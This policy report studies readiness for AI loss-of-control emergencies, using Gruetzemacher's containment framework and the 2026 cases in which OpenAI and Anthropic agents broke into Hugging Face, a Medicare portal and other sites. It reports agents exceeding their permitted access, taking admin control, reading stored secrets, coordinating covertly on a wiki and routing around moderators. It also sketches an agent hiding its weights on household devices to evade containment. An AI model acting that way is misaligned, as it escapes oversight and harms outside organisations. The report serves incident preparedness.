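Gruetzemacher gives the most systematic account of what containment might require. An AI system that has escaped control still depends on data centres, networks and power, and in the long run on factories and robots. Responders can contain it by cutting off some of these. Gruetzemacher sorts such measures into three classes by how disruptive they are. He also distinguishes adversarial incidents, in which an AI works against the people trying to stop it, from accidental ones, such as many agents reacting to each other faster than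 people can follow.

| Class | Extent of the disruption | Measures against an adversarial AI | Measures in an accident |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | One data centre at most | Closer monitoring, isolation of the system | Automatic kill switches, mandatory human approval |
| 1 | Some critical infrastructure | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power | Emergency shutdown orders, separation of national networks |
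| 2 | Widespread loss of critical infrastructure | Shutdown of power and production | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries |

Circuit breakers suit accidents because they act automatically and are easy to reset. Against an adversary, Gruetzemacher recommends an escalating series of deliberate steps, each of which needs approval at a higher level and stays in place until responders have confirmed that the threat is gone. If they lift these measures too early, a hidden copy of the AI could restart.

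The distinction is useful, but responders may not know in the first hours which kind of incident they face, and Gruetzemacher's framework doesn't cover detection or verification. Mistaking an adversary for an accident seems worse than the reverse, because responders would reset the breaker and let the AI continue. That is a reason to keep less disruptive measures in place until someone finds the cause. But a false alarm could itself be a catastrophe if it triggered the most drastic measures. Gruetzemacher thinks a Class 2 shutdown would disrupt medical, food and water supplies for billions of people.

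Gruetzemacher argues that circuit breakers could be in use now with little political difficulty, as they already are in stock markets, power grids and nuclear plants. This is fairly convincing for a breaker within a single company but seems too optimistic for a national one. A stock exchange watches one number, the price, and has clear authority to halt trading. Nobody has agreed on a comparable number for AI agents, and many companies own the systems that a national breaker would have to stop.

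Most of what existed at the end of 2026 belongs in Class 0. The US practices cover how a company can stop its own agents. On 12 October 2026 Britain announced a programme to develop ways of responding to incidents involving AI agents and containing them, so those tools are still to be developed. China has taken at least one mild national measure. In early 2026 its regulators restricted an open-source agent called OpenClaw at state-owned companies and government agencies, citing data security. This kept the agent out of some sensitive places, which is much easier than removing an agent that resists removal.

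### Removing the threat and recovering

An AI that seems to have been contained may only be dormant. Gruetzemacher describes how an agent might split its weights across thousands of household devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and reassembles the model once people relax. No AI is known to have done this, and the agent would first need to get passwords for all those devices. But the scenario shows why responders can't treat inactivity as proof that containment worked. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting data centres in a safe mode with limited functions until technicians have checked them. The ten US practices include a simpler step, verifying and strengthening containment before letting agents resume work.

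A government will also find it easier to order a shutdown if the country can live through one. Gruetzemacher therefore wants investment in food supplies, medicines and backup power, which would help in many other disasters. A second kind of investment would limit what an escaped AI could take over, for example by building robots that need a person's cryptographic approval before they act. The general idea is sound, and much of the case for it doesn't depend on how likely a loss of control is. But the work is slow and expensive, and existing AI plans concentrate on the companies and their models instead.

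### What is missing

The table sums up the stock of plans. "Unclear" means that public information doesn't settle the matter.

| Plan or institution | Main use | Binding? | Who pays? | Practised? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten US practices | Every stage | No | Companies | Drills recommended |
| White House Accord | Preparation | No | Mostly companies | Unclear |
| Company safety policies | Preparation | Partly, through California's law | Companies | Model tests yes, emergencies unclear |
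| California reporting law | Reporting | Yes | Mostly companies | Unclear |
| New York reporting law | Reporting | From January 2027 | Mostly companies | Not yet in force |
| EU Code of Practice | Preparation and reporting | No, but linked to a binding law | Companies | Unclear |
| Super Intelligence Force | Coordination | No known power over companies | Unclear | Unclear |
| China's national plan | Every stage | On government bodies | Existing emergency system | In other kinds of disaster |
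| China's AI guidelines | Every stage | No | Companies | Unclear |
| British programme | Response and containment | No | Unclear | Still in development |
| US-China channel | Communication | No | Unclear | Unclear |

Nearly all the binding rules are requirements to publish policies and report incidents. Reports are useful, but they don't stop an agent. Companies bear most of the costs, which is reasonable for protecting their own systems but works less well for things that benefit everyone, such as a shared list of emergency contacts or a team that compares evidence from rival companies.

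Somani and colleagues recommended a shared definition of loss of control with criteria for detecting it, clear escalation procedures with regular exercises, better information sharing, and fast, flexible containment measures. Since July 2025, the three US agencies have defined a control incident, which gives American companies a common term. California's reporting law has also taken effect, and New York's is about to. But the definitions from the US agencies, the EU Code and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still cover quite different events, so two governments could disagree about whether an emergency was under way.

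The biggest gap is probably in moving from a company's response to a national one. Suppose a developer finds that one of its agents has spread to three cloud providers, and one of them won't shut down the affected machines because hospitals use them. Somebody then has to judge the evidence, weigh the harm to patients and give an order that the provider has to obey. None of the plans in the table clearly assigns that decision to a particular official. A president or prime minister could probably improvise an order under general emergency powers, but the agent might spread further while lawyers review it.

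Lack of practice is the other clear weakness. In June 2024, CISA gathered more than 50 AI experts from government and industry at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia, to work through an imaginary AI incident. SecurityWeek reported that the participants tested their response procedures and looked for better ways to share information. The exercise was a useful start, but it dealt with incidents that endanger an AI system, its data or connected systems. It took place two years before the escapes of 2026, and an exercise written today would presumably have an AI agent cause the incident.

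### Does ordinary cybersecurity already cover most of it?

Some people think AI emergencies require little that is new, because security teams already know how to find an intruder, cut off its access and restore systems from clean copies. Much evidence supports this view. NIST, NSA and CISA based their ten practices on NIST's existing cybersecurity standards and refer to them throughout. Almost any company could use the same ten headings in a plan for dealing with hackers. Even Gruetzemacher's stages for handling a loss of control closely follow a 2012 NIST guide to computer security incidents.

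The summer's escapes also seem to have involved ordinary security weaknesses. Security experts told Johnson's publication, CyberScoop, that the test environments lacked proper technical controls and outside monitoring. Critics ask why Anthropic and OpenAI use small research groups such as METR and Redwood Research for safety tests and help with incidents, when established security firms respond to break-ins every day. The criticism is partly fair, since regular practice seems to matter a lot in other emergencies. But those firms have had little practice at working out why a model did something, so a company would benefit from hiring both.

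For an incident within one company, the cybersecurity view is mostly right, and following existing standards would probably prevent more harm in the next year than any new framework. The view is less convincing for incidents that don't involve breaking into anything. The three US agencies point out that an AI system is the source of a control incident, while a computer system or its data is the target of a cybersecurity incident. An agent could move money without permission, operate machinery in ways nobody approved or send messages to outsiders, all through access it was supposed to have. Security software that looks for intruders might not detect any of this.

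Control incidents also differ from ordinary cyberattacks in who holds the evidence. After a cyberattack, the victim can examine its own machines, but the attacker is usually out of reach. In a control incident, the agent's operator may have a complete record of what the agent did and why, while the victim sees only a strange login. The agencies therefore want companies to set up a channel for outsiders to report that an agent has reached their systems. The victim would still have to work out whose agent it was to know which company to contact.

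## How quickly were the AI incidents of 2026 detected and contained?

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic discovered that AI agents they were testing or training had entered other organisations' computers without permission. Meta reported similar break-ins during its tests. None of these incidents came close to a loss of control, but they tested readiness because people had to notice them, decide what to do and act.

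The table gives the main dates for four well-documented cases. The Anthropic column covers three separate break-ins, and OpenAI's agents caused the other cases.

| | Hugging Face | Anthropic's tests | Australia's Medicare portal | Wikimedia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 11 July | April, for the earliest | 19 June | Possibly by May |
| Detection | Week of 13 July, by Hugging Face | 23–24 July, by Anthropic | By 12 August, by OpenAI | After press reports, by Wikimedia |
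| Containment | Hugging Face ended the intrusion; OpenAI halted the test on 19–20 July | Anthropic halted its tests on 23 July | OpenAI found no continuing access | Unclear |
| Developer tells the victim | 20 July | 27 July | 10 September | Unclear |
| Public disclosure | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 30 July | 24 September, by the prime minister | 5 October, by Wikimedia |
| Government action | Alabama subpoena in August, EU questions by October | EU questions by October | Taskforce and rapid review | None known |

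### Three warnings before the Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents broke into part of its systems while trying to solve a cybersecurity test. They ran code on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

OpenAI had three earlier warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents, and agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to the test but advised that it didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded an internal service, responders found that agents had also gained administrator control of it. They took the service offline that day and made repairs. The cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and agents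 reached the internet again the next day.

OpenAI's main problem before the breach was therefore interpreting the warnings. The monitoring tool and on-call staff were in place, and both worked on 27 June until someone had to judge how serious the alert was. OpenAI had no clear rule for which kinds of agent behaviour should halt a test, and the leaders in charge of incident response didn't grasp the significance of the agents' messages. OpenAI has since begun to write such rules and to specify who can pause or restart a test. Stopping the test on 27 June might not have been enough, given how quickly agents got out after the July repairs, so restarting it was probably the more harmful mistake.

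Hugging Face noticed the intrusion without OpenAI's help. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company credits a system that uses language models to sort security alerts. Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*.

Staff then had to go through more than 17,000 recorded events to work out what the agents had done. The commercial AI models they tried first rejected their requests because the providers' safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker. The staff switched to a Chinese open-weight model on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. Hugging Face now advises others to choose and check such a model before an incident. It also changed its alerts so that a serious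 one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The agents had spread through its systems over a weekend, so this change suggests that weekend cover had been weak.

When Hugging Face went public on 16 July, it had reported the attack to the police but didn't know who was responsible, according to The Record. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was affected. The companies linked their investigations on 20 July, when they compared stolen credentials and found that some matched. Hugging Face's investigators had also come across the name of an OpenAI server. With a routine for comparing evidence, the companies might have made the link a few days sooner.

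OpenAI was also somewhat lucky to discover its role when it did. Its investigation started with an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, which was separate from the Hugging Face break-in. Responders began stopping the test five and a half hours later, at 17:37. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. OpenAI fully blocked the test the next day, and on 25 July it stopped all use of the research model mainly responsible. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version from the same family.

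This account of the response relies largely on OpenAI's own statements. METR and Redwood Research published an independent review, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). That period leaves out all three warnings and everything OpenAI did after 19 July.

### Anthropic needed a day to find what it had missed for months

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three incidents Anthropic found. In these incidents, Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations after Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation. In the most serious one, Claude gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data.

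Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day the search began, and had identified the three incidents by the next day. The full search covered 141,006 test runs. Anthropic notified the organisations on Monday 27 July. By 30 July it had reached two of them, neither of which had noticed anything, and was still trying to contact the third.

The earliest incident went unnoticed for roughly three to four months. Deciding to stop the tests took less than a day, and notifying the victims took three more days. The search was quick because Anthropic had kept detailed records, but nobody had been checking them thoroughly enough. Anthropic thinks monitoring the tests as they ran would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

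Both companies also believe that safeguards they already used on public models would have caught or blocked this kind of behaviour. That is easy to claim afterwards, but if it's true, they had suitable tools and weren't using them in the tests. Companies have a good reason to switch off safeguards that block a model's actions, since they want to measure everything the model can do, but a monitor that only alerts staff wouldn't affect the results.

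In two of the incidents, something other than Anthropic's staff limited the damage. In one, Claude published a malicious software package in a public registry, and the registry's automatic security system removed it after about an hour. By then, 15 outside systems had run it. In the other, the model stopped by itself after concluding that its target was real. But an older model reached the same conclusion about its own target and carried on, so responders can't count on a model to stop.

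### Why the Medicare breach took 97 days to become public

In the early hours of 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The agent accessed public and non-public files (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said no personal information was believed to have been accessed (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

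The government later released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case. The table divides the time using the account of these documents in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) and the date of Albanese's announcement.

| Step | Completed | Days taken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI finds the breach in its records | 12 August at the latest | Up to 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | At least 29 |
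| Services Australia confirms the weakness in its portal | 15 September | 5 |
| The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 19 September | 4 |
| Albanese tells the public | 24 September | 5 |

OpenAI accounts for 83 of the 97 days. It found the breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs, which explains some of the delay in finding it. The delay in reporting it is harder to excuse. On 28 July, in an update to its first statement on Hugging Face, OpenAI (2026) had promised to keep notifying the owners of affected services directly. Yet it waited at least 29 days after recording the Medicare breach before it told Services Australia. The agent was no longer in the portal, but the weakness remained, and somebody else could have used it in the meantime.

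OpenAI sent its email at 2:42 a.m. to an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Services Australia checked that inbox once a day and found the message about 36 hours later, on a Friday afternoon. Its staff began testing the claim on Monday. The agency had a round-the-clock security centre, but the warning hadn't gone there.

Australia also had a National Cyber Security Coordinator and an AI Safety Institute, but neither learned of the breach until nine days after the email. Direct contact between OpenAI and any of these bodies could have saved several days. That would have made little difference to the total time here, but it could matter a great deal in a faster emergency.

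The government improvised much of its response. It set up a taskforce and ordered its agencies to conduct a rapid review. The case has also strengthened its argument for AI safety legislation in 2027. The messages also show that officials worried OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready to.

### Wikimedia had to investigate for itself

The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, began looking for OpenAI's agents after press reports that they had misused other websites. It published its findings on 5 October (Greig, 2026, *Wikimedia Foundation*). Agents had attempted edits without the approval that Wikipedia requires for bots, tried and failed to compromise a note-taking tool, and made millions of automated requests. Wikimedia found no evidence that they had stolen anything from it.

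Traffic from OpenAI's agents may have contributed to a partial outage of the Wikidata Query Service in May, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026). If so, Wikimedia's engineers dealt with the outage almost five months before the foundation published a likely cause. They had records of the traffic and knew how to restore a website, but had no easy way to tell that the traffic came from an AI company's agents. Wikimedia wants agents to identify themselves to the sites they use, which would make ordinary traffic easier to trace, though an agent that breaks other rules might not identify itself.

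In a similar incident, agents used DseWiki, a nearly dormant German programming wiki, as a private message board for about two months. Moderators began deleting the pages in June, and one agent responded by directing the others to a backup page, according to Fortune (2026). Independent researchers linked the activity to OpenAI in a report that September. The moderators noticed something was wrong, but deleting pages didn't stop the agents, which someone else was running.

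### Incidents that nobody has found

Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic could stop a test within hours of deciding to. The longer delays came from failing to notice an incident, misjudging a warning or waiting to tell the victim. In these cases, closer monitoring and clear rules about whom to tell would have saved much more time than better shutdown tools.

But the known cases probably make detection look faster than it usually is, because incidents nobody has found don't have a detection date. After the DseWiki report, volunteers kept discovering other sites agents had used, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Companies' own searches can miss incidents too. Anthropic's July review covered cybersecurity tests, and a search limited to such tests wouldn't have found the agent that entered the Medicare portal, because that agent had an ordinary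 research task.

These incidents were also unusually easy to contain. The agents ran on computers that their developers controlled, and halting a test delays a company's research but doesn't cut off customers. Nobody had to find stolen copies of a model or order a cloud provider to shut down machines that hospitals were using. The harm was also limited, so the cases provide little evidence of how governments would perform if people were in danger and officials had hours to respond.

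### Does Europe's AI law cover tests?

Official inquiries began well after the agents had been stopped. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach in late August, and other states' attorneys general asked the company to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models on 2 August, 12 days after OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave it documents, but its AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The requests to leading developers cover security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, drawing partly on Euronews, 2026, *EU's AI rules face first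 enforcement test over lab incidents*).

By 6 December the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies. It could open formal cases that month or in January, which could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

The AI Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that the Commission therefore has no authority over the incidents, because they happened during testing. People familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The lawyers' argument seems strongest for OpenAI's research model, which the company never meant to release. It seems weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved in the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI was already selling a version of that model with more safeguards.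 If the exemption covers all such testing, the Commission will have little power over the stage when developers run their most capable models with some safeguards switched off.

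## How can readiness for AI emergencies be built and kept?

In the incidents of 2026, closer monitoring and clear rules about whom to warn would have saved the most time. Neither is very hard to arrange, but somebody has to pay for them every year, even when nothing goes wrong, and the benefits would often go to other people.

### Why there is too little standby capacity

A company that keeps a spare vaccine factory ready, for example, pays for it every year but can earn the money back only in a pandemic, when politicians and the public press it to keep prices low. Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023), in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, note that COVID-19 vaccines sold for $6 to $40. An earlier estimate put the social value of capacity to make one more course a year at $5,800 in early 2021. A fixed price also gives producers little reason to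 hurry, since they earn the same for a dose in September as for one in March.

Governments have more reason to invest, but part of the benefit goes to other countries. A country with its own reserve competes less for scarce factory space in a pandemic, which helps countries that paid nothing. Each government may therefore wait for the others. Yet Glennerster and colleagues calculate that the United States would gain $61 billion by preparing alone, and Brazil $15 billion, so free-riding can't fully explain the underinvestment. A bigger reason is probably that the costs come before the next election and the benefits may come decades after it.

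AI developers face a similar gap. If a developer catches a runaway agent in an hour instead of a week, much of the benefit goes to the owners of the computers the agent would have entered. Lawsuits and embarrassment give the developer some reason to care about those owners, but only if someone traces the agent back to the developer.

### What preparing for pandemics could return

Glennerster and colleagues used records of epidemics since 1600 to measure how much rarer large epidemics are than small ones, and the last 20 years of those records to estimate how often epidemics of any size now occur. They estimated that a pandemic at least as severe as COVID-19 has about a 1% chance of occurring each year. They then put a money value on deaths, lost output and lost schooling, and found that pandemics cost the world an average of $712 billion a year, nearly three-quarters of it from deaths.

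Their proposed programme would spend $60 billion at the start on vaccine factories and supplies, then $5 billion a year to maintain them. It would let the world make enough vaccine for 70% of its population within six months, and reach that coverage about seven months sooner than under a fairly capable alternative, in which governments also pay for production before trials finish but don't start expanding capacity until the pandemic begins.

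| Present value, $ billion | Prepare in advance | Wait for the pandemic | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Costs | 50 | 15 | 35 |
| Benefits | 785 | 246 | 539 |
| Net benefit | 735 | 231 | 504 |

These figures run only to the end of the next major pandemic and discount future amounts by 4% a year. The costs are lower than the spending because the factories could make other vaccines between pandemics.

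Each extra dollar of cost therefore brings about $15 of benefit. The gain was still at least $288 billion when any one assumption was varied within plausible limits, and waiting would be the better choice only if pandemics were at least 20 times less likely than estimated. A programme half the size would still gain $303 billion, so the first $30 billion does more good than the second.

The model assumes that reserve factories mostly work, but the American standby sites did not. Glennerster and colleagues acknowledge such failures and want owners to use reserved capacity for other vaccines, partly so that buyers can see whether it works. By their estimate, the programme could fall well short of expectations and still be worthwhile, but this doesn't show that a government would run it well.

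### What nobody knows about the returns for AI

A similar calculation for AI would lack most of its inputs.

| Input | Pandemics | AI emergencies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly chance | About 1% for one as bad as COVID-19 | No comparable history |
| Size of the loss | Estimated from past pandemics | Anywhere from modest to human extinction |
| Time saved by preparing | About seven months | Days in some 2026 incidents, unknown in worse ones |
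| Share of harm that faster action prevents | Half of the remaining harm, by assumption | Unknown |
| Cost | $60 billion, then $5 billion a year | Known only for some pieces, such as existing institutes |
| Useful work between emergencies | Recovers 70% of the cost, by assumption | Possibly a large share |

One can still calculate how likely an emergency would have to be for a response programme to pay for itself. Suppose the programme costs $200 million a year, an AI emergency would cost $100 billion, and readiness would prevent 10% of the loss. The programme breaks even if the chance of an emergency is 2% a year. If readiness would prevent only 1% of the loss, the chance has to be 20% a year. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is may still agree that the risk is above 2% a year.

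Better data would help. The pandemic estimate extrapolates from frequent small epidemics to rare large ones, and records of control incidents and near-misses could eventually allow the same for AI. But this only works if large AI failures are bigger versions of small ones, and they may have quite different causes.

### Contracts signed in advance

A government could pay cloud companies to keep someone on duty who can suspend a customer's machines within 15 minutes of an authorised request. The contract would settle who may make the request, what evidence they must give, and who compensates a customer whose machines were stopped by mistake. A national cybersecurity agency is probably the best body to manage the contract, since it already has staff on duty at night.

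The Strategist's *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026) recommended such arrangements in February, including a review of whether Australia's infrastructure law covers the companies that supply computing power for AI. It warned that emergency officials and AI companies shouldn't meet for the first time during a crisis. Roughly this happened later that year, when OpenAI's warning about the Medicare breach sat unread in a general inbox.

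A government should buy response times and staff hours from AI and cloud companies instead of a general promise to help. The argument comes from vaccine contracts, where Glennerster and colleagues prefer reserving factory capacity to ordering doses, because a supplier that has promised only doses can save money by building too little capacity and delivering late. The main weakness of a contract for emergency help is that it can look sound for years without working. Unannounced test requests would reveal most such failures, and the government could pay companies less when they miss the deadline.

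### Practising on representative incidents

Vaccine researchers who follow the prototype-pathogen strategy study one or two viruses from each family in depth. AI safety institutes and developers could similarly study a few representative incidents, such as a stolen model, an agent that breaks out of a test environment, a fault shared by thousands of copies of one agent, and an AI-assisted attack on hospital software. For each, they would work out which records responders need and who holds them, then build and test tools to stop the system.

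The approach depends on incidents in the same family having similar remedies, and nobody yet knows whether they do. One way to find out is to write a procedure for one incident and try it on another that its writers haven't seen. The Hugging Face and Medicare break-ins would make a good pair. The same steps for saving records and warning the owner would have applied to both, but a procedure written only for test environments would not have covered the Medicare break-in.

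### Agreements drafted beforehand

The London think tank Chatham House recommends that governments write "off-the-shelf" agreements before a crisis creates the will to sign them. Its example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down hydrofluorocarbons, gases used mainly for cooling. An American-led draft was ready years before other countries agreed to it.

Chatham House sets three conditions for such a draft. Countries should settle its scope, main obligations and wording in advance. It should have separate parts that they can combine to suit the crisis. And it should rely on existing bodies for enforcement, so that countries don't have to create new ones in a hurry. An AI version might commit countries to share evidence about a runaway agent and to suspend its access to their data centres. Foreign ministries would have to negotiate it, with technical help from the AI safety institutes.

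Kigali shows that an early draft can speed up a treaty, but it's weak evidence about emergencies, because the countries had years to negotiate and an AI agent might spread within hours. Domestic drafts are probably more useful in an emergency that fast. Chatham House also suggests emergency powers that take effect automatically under conditions defined in advance, such as the power to demand data from a company or restrict a system temporarily. It wants courts to be able to review the use of these powers, which is important because a government could otherwise use an AI scare to shut down services it dislikes.

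Even a well-written agreement works only if leaders choose to use it. A government that suspects a rival of causing the incident may refuse to share evidence, even if it has signed an agreement to do so.

### Exercises that lead to repairs

Exercise Cygnus exposed gaps in Britain's pandemic plans that officials then failed to fill. Legislators could make such neglect harder by requiring the responsible agency to publish each finding, name an official to fix the problem and set aside money for the work. The agency would then have to repeat the failed part of the exercise within six months. A national emergency agency could run AI exercises under these rules, and the government's auditors could check the fixes.

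Organisers would still be tempted to choose an easy scenario or write findings so vague that anyone can claim to have dealt with them. Unannounced tests are harder to weaken in these ways. An official could send a realistic warning about an AI agent to every major public agency at 2 a.m. on a Saturday, then measure how long the warning takes to reach someone who can act. A test like this would have exposed the problem with the Medicare inbox at almost no cost.

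### Regular work and published results

A response corps also needs something to do between emergencies. For AI, the most useful work would probably be investigating the control incidents and near-misses that companies already have. An AI safety institute could send a small team to each serious case, which would give its staff practice and companies a reason to know them. But routine cases may crowd out practice at rarer tasks, such as stopping one agent at several cloud companies at once, so the institute would have to reserve time for those.

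Published measures could show whether these efforts are working. Scores for general readiness predicted little about response speed in the COVID-19 pandemic, so timing particular tasks would be better. An independent evaluator could measure how long a company takes to identify which of its agents contacted an outside computer, revoke that agent's credentials and reach the computer's owner.

Companies may resist publication. When METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company let METR publish its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. That reason would hardly apply to response times, which reveal little about how to build a model.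 But attackers could use response times to identify the slowest company, so the evaluator might give a company a few months to improve before publishing its results.

### How readiness is lost

Preparations can disappear even after they have proved useful. On 5 August 2025 the US health department, HHS, began to wind down BARDA's work on mRNA vaccines, affecting 22 projects worth nearly $500 million. HHS ended some contracts, removed the mRNA work from others and rejected proposals from companies including Pfizer. It let a few late-stage projects finish and did not change other uses of mRNA, but BARDA would start no new mRNA vaccine projects. HHS had already cancelled a $590 million award to Moderna for vaccines against bird flu and other pandemic threats, according to CIDRAP's *HHS cancels funding for Moderna's candidate H5 avian flu and pandemic vaccines*.

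The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said the data showed that mRNA vaccines "fail to protect effectively against upper respiratory infections like COVID and flu". He wanted to move the money to vaccines that would keep working as viruses mutate, and HHS named whole-virus vaccines as one example. According to TechTarget, critics replied that mRNA vaccines prevent severe illness and death and that manufacturers can update them quickly. Jerome Adams, surgeon general in Trump's first term, said the decision would cost lives (BioPharm International, 2025).

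The main advantages of mRNA vaccines in an emergency are speed and fewer deaths. Kennedy was right that protection against catching COVID-19 weakens as the virus changes, but that is a poor reason to give up mRNA for emergencies. Whole-virus vaccines are a particularly odd replacement because they are slow to adapt to a new virus.

Some of the lost work has new funding. In December 2025 CEPI agreed to pay up to $54.3 million for a late-stage trial of Moderna's bird flu vaccine, according to Bloomberg Government's *Moderna Gets Bird Flu Shot Funding After HHS Ends Contract* (2025). That is less than a tenth of the cancelled award, though the award also covered other vaccines. BioPharma Dive reported that in return, if regulators approve the vaccine, Moderna will reserve 20% of its production capacity for poorer countries in a flu pandemic. The FDA had also approved Moderna's mRNA vaccine for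 seasonal flu by August 2026, which is evidence against the claim that mRNA vaccines don't work against flu. Pecci (2026), in *FDA nod is just the first hurdle*, warns that public scepticism about mRNA could limit its use. Still, a product that people buy every year may keep factories running and staff practised without emergency funding.

BARDA is still doing some preparation. In August 2026 it raised a prize for antiviral drugs that work against whole families of viruses to $150 million, according to ASPR's *BARDA Announces SMART Antiviral Prize Concept Stage Winners* (2026). States and local communities, however, have lost an estimated $11.4 billion in pandemic funds since January 2025, according to Abramsky's *Experts Sound the Alarm* (2026), a critical article in the left-leaning outlet Truthout.

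Funding often falls after a crisis because people lose interest, but in this case officials also opposed mRNA technology itself. A long contract gives limited protection against such opposition if the government can cancel it. CEPI's support suggests that several independent funders are safer than one. An AI response team that depends on one agency's budget could disappear as quickly as the mRNA projects did. If several countries funded the team, it would probably lose only part of its staff if one withdrew.

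### How quickly AI readiness ages

Even with steady funding, preparations for AI emergencies may go out of date much faster than a vaccine factory. Researchers at METR measure a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes in 50% of attempts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that time horizons double about every 3.6 months on a set of mostly software tasks (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). The best public models had reached about 27 hours by November 2026.

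Suppose a company tests a safeguard against a model with a 27-hour horizon. The table shows how much model horizons will have grown by the next test if the trend continues.

| Time between tests | Growth in the horizon | Horizon just before the next test (hours) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 33 |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 48 |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 86 |
| 12 months | 10 times | 272 |

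With yearly tests, the company's latest result at the end of the year would be for a model that could do about three days of skilled work, while its current models could do nearly seven weeks of it. If a test takes six weeks to run and report, the length of task that models can do grows by about 30% before anyone reads the result.

This doesn't mean the safeguard becomes ten times weaker, because the horizon measures success at tasks, not at getting around safeguards. Epoch AI, a research group that also finds faster progress, cautions that the acceleration may not extend to work whose results are hard to check. The monitoring models that companies use as safeguards should also improve.

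How quickly a safeguard becomes outdated probably depends on what it relies on. A monitor that works because agents are bad at hiding their actions could fail as soon as they get better at it. Removing an agent's network connection works about as well against a strong agent as against a weak one, as long as nobody has overlooked another route out. Companies therefore need to retest some safeguards much more often than others. It would make more sense to retest a monitor with every new model than once a year, and to finish the test before giving the model wide access.

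Written plans also go out of date, but in different ways. A list of emergency contacts becomes outdated when people change jobs, even if the models don't improve. If a rule gives an executive an hour to approve a shutdown, that hour may become too long as agents become able to do more in it.

### Could AI do the research during the crisis?

If AI can do months of research in days, paying for research on emergencies that might never happen may seem wasteful. Governments could instead wait for an emergency and then set thousands of AI agents to work on it. This objection is serious, and much stronger than it was a year ago.

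Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's study of Anthropic suggested AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress there. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. If responders could measure the fault behind an emergency as easily, AI might well find a remedy faster than any human team.

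But the agents could make progress because researchers had already defined each fault and found a way to measure it. Responders to an unfamiliar failure might first have to work out what to measure, and AI seems much worse at this. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff didn't consider any of the tests useful, as Newsroom America also reported.

METR also had models score philosophical arguments, and the models did worse than people. That task is very different from emergency work, and a model that can test many ideas overnight has less need to pick the right one first. But responders would still need a way to tell which idea had worked.

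AI seems good at reaching a goal when a computer can check the result, but less reliable at choosing the goal. The time AI saves in an emergency will therefore depend on whether responders have a quick, trustworthy test of success. When AI produces findings faster than people can check them, a backlog can build up, as it has with unrepaired software flaws.

| Stage | What AI can speed up | What still takes people's time |
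| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | Sorting through alerts | Deciding which ones are serious |
| Decision | Comparing options | Authorising a shutdown and taking responsibility for it |
| Design | Most research with a clear measure of success | Choosing the aim when there is no such measure |
| Testing | Tests on software | Clinical trials and checks for unexpected harm |
| Production | Planning and troubleshooting | Building and staffing factories |
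| Delivery | Updating hosted models | Repairing equipment and persuading people to act |

Suppose a response takes 30 days of research, 10 of testing, 5 of decisions and 5 of delivery, one after another. If AI cuts the research to one day, the total falls from 50 days to 21. Speeding up the research further would save less than a day, while settling the decisions in advance could save almost five. So AI-run research weakens the case for paying people to do some research early, but leaves the case for contracts, legal powers and trained responders about as strong as before.

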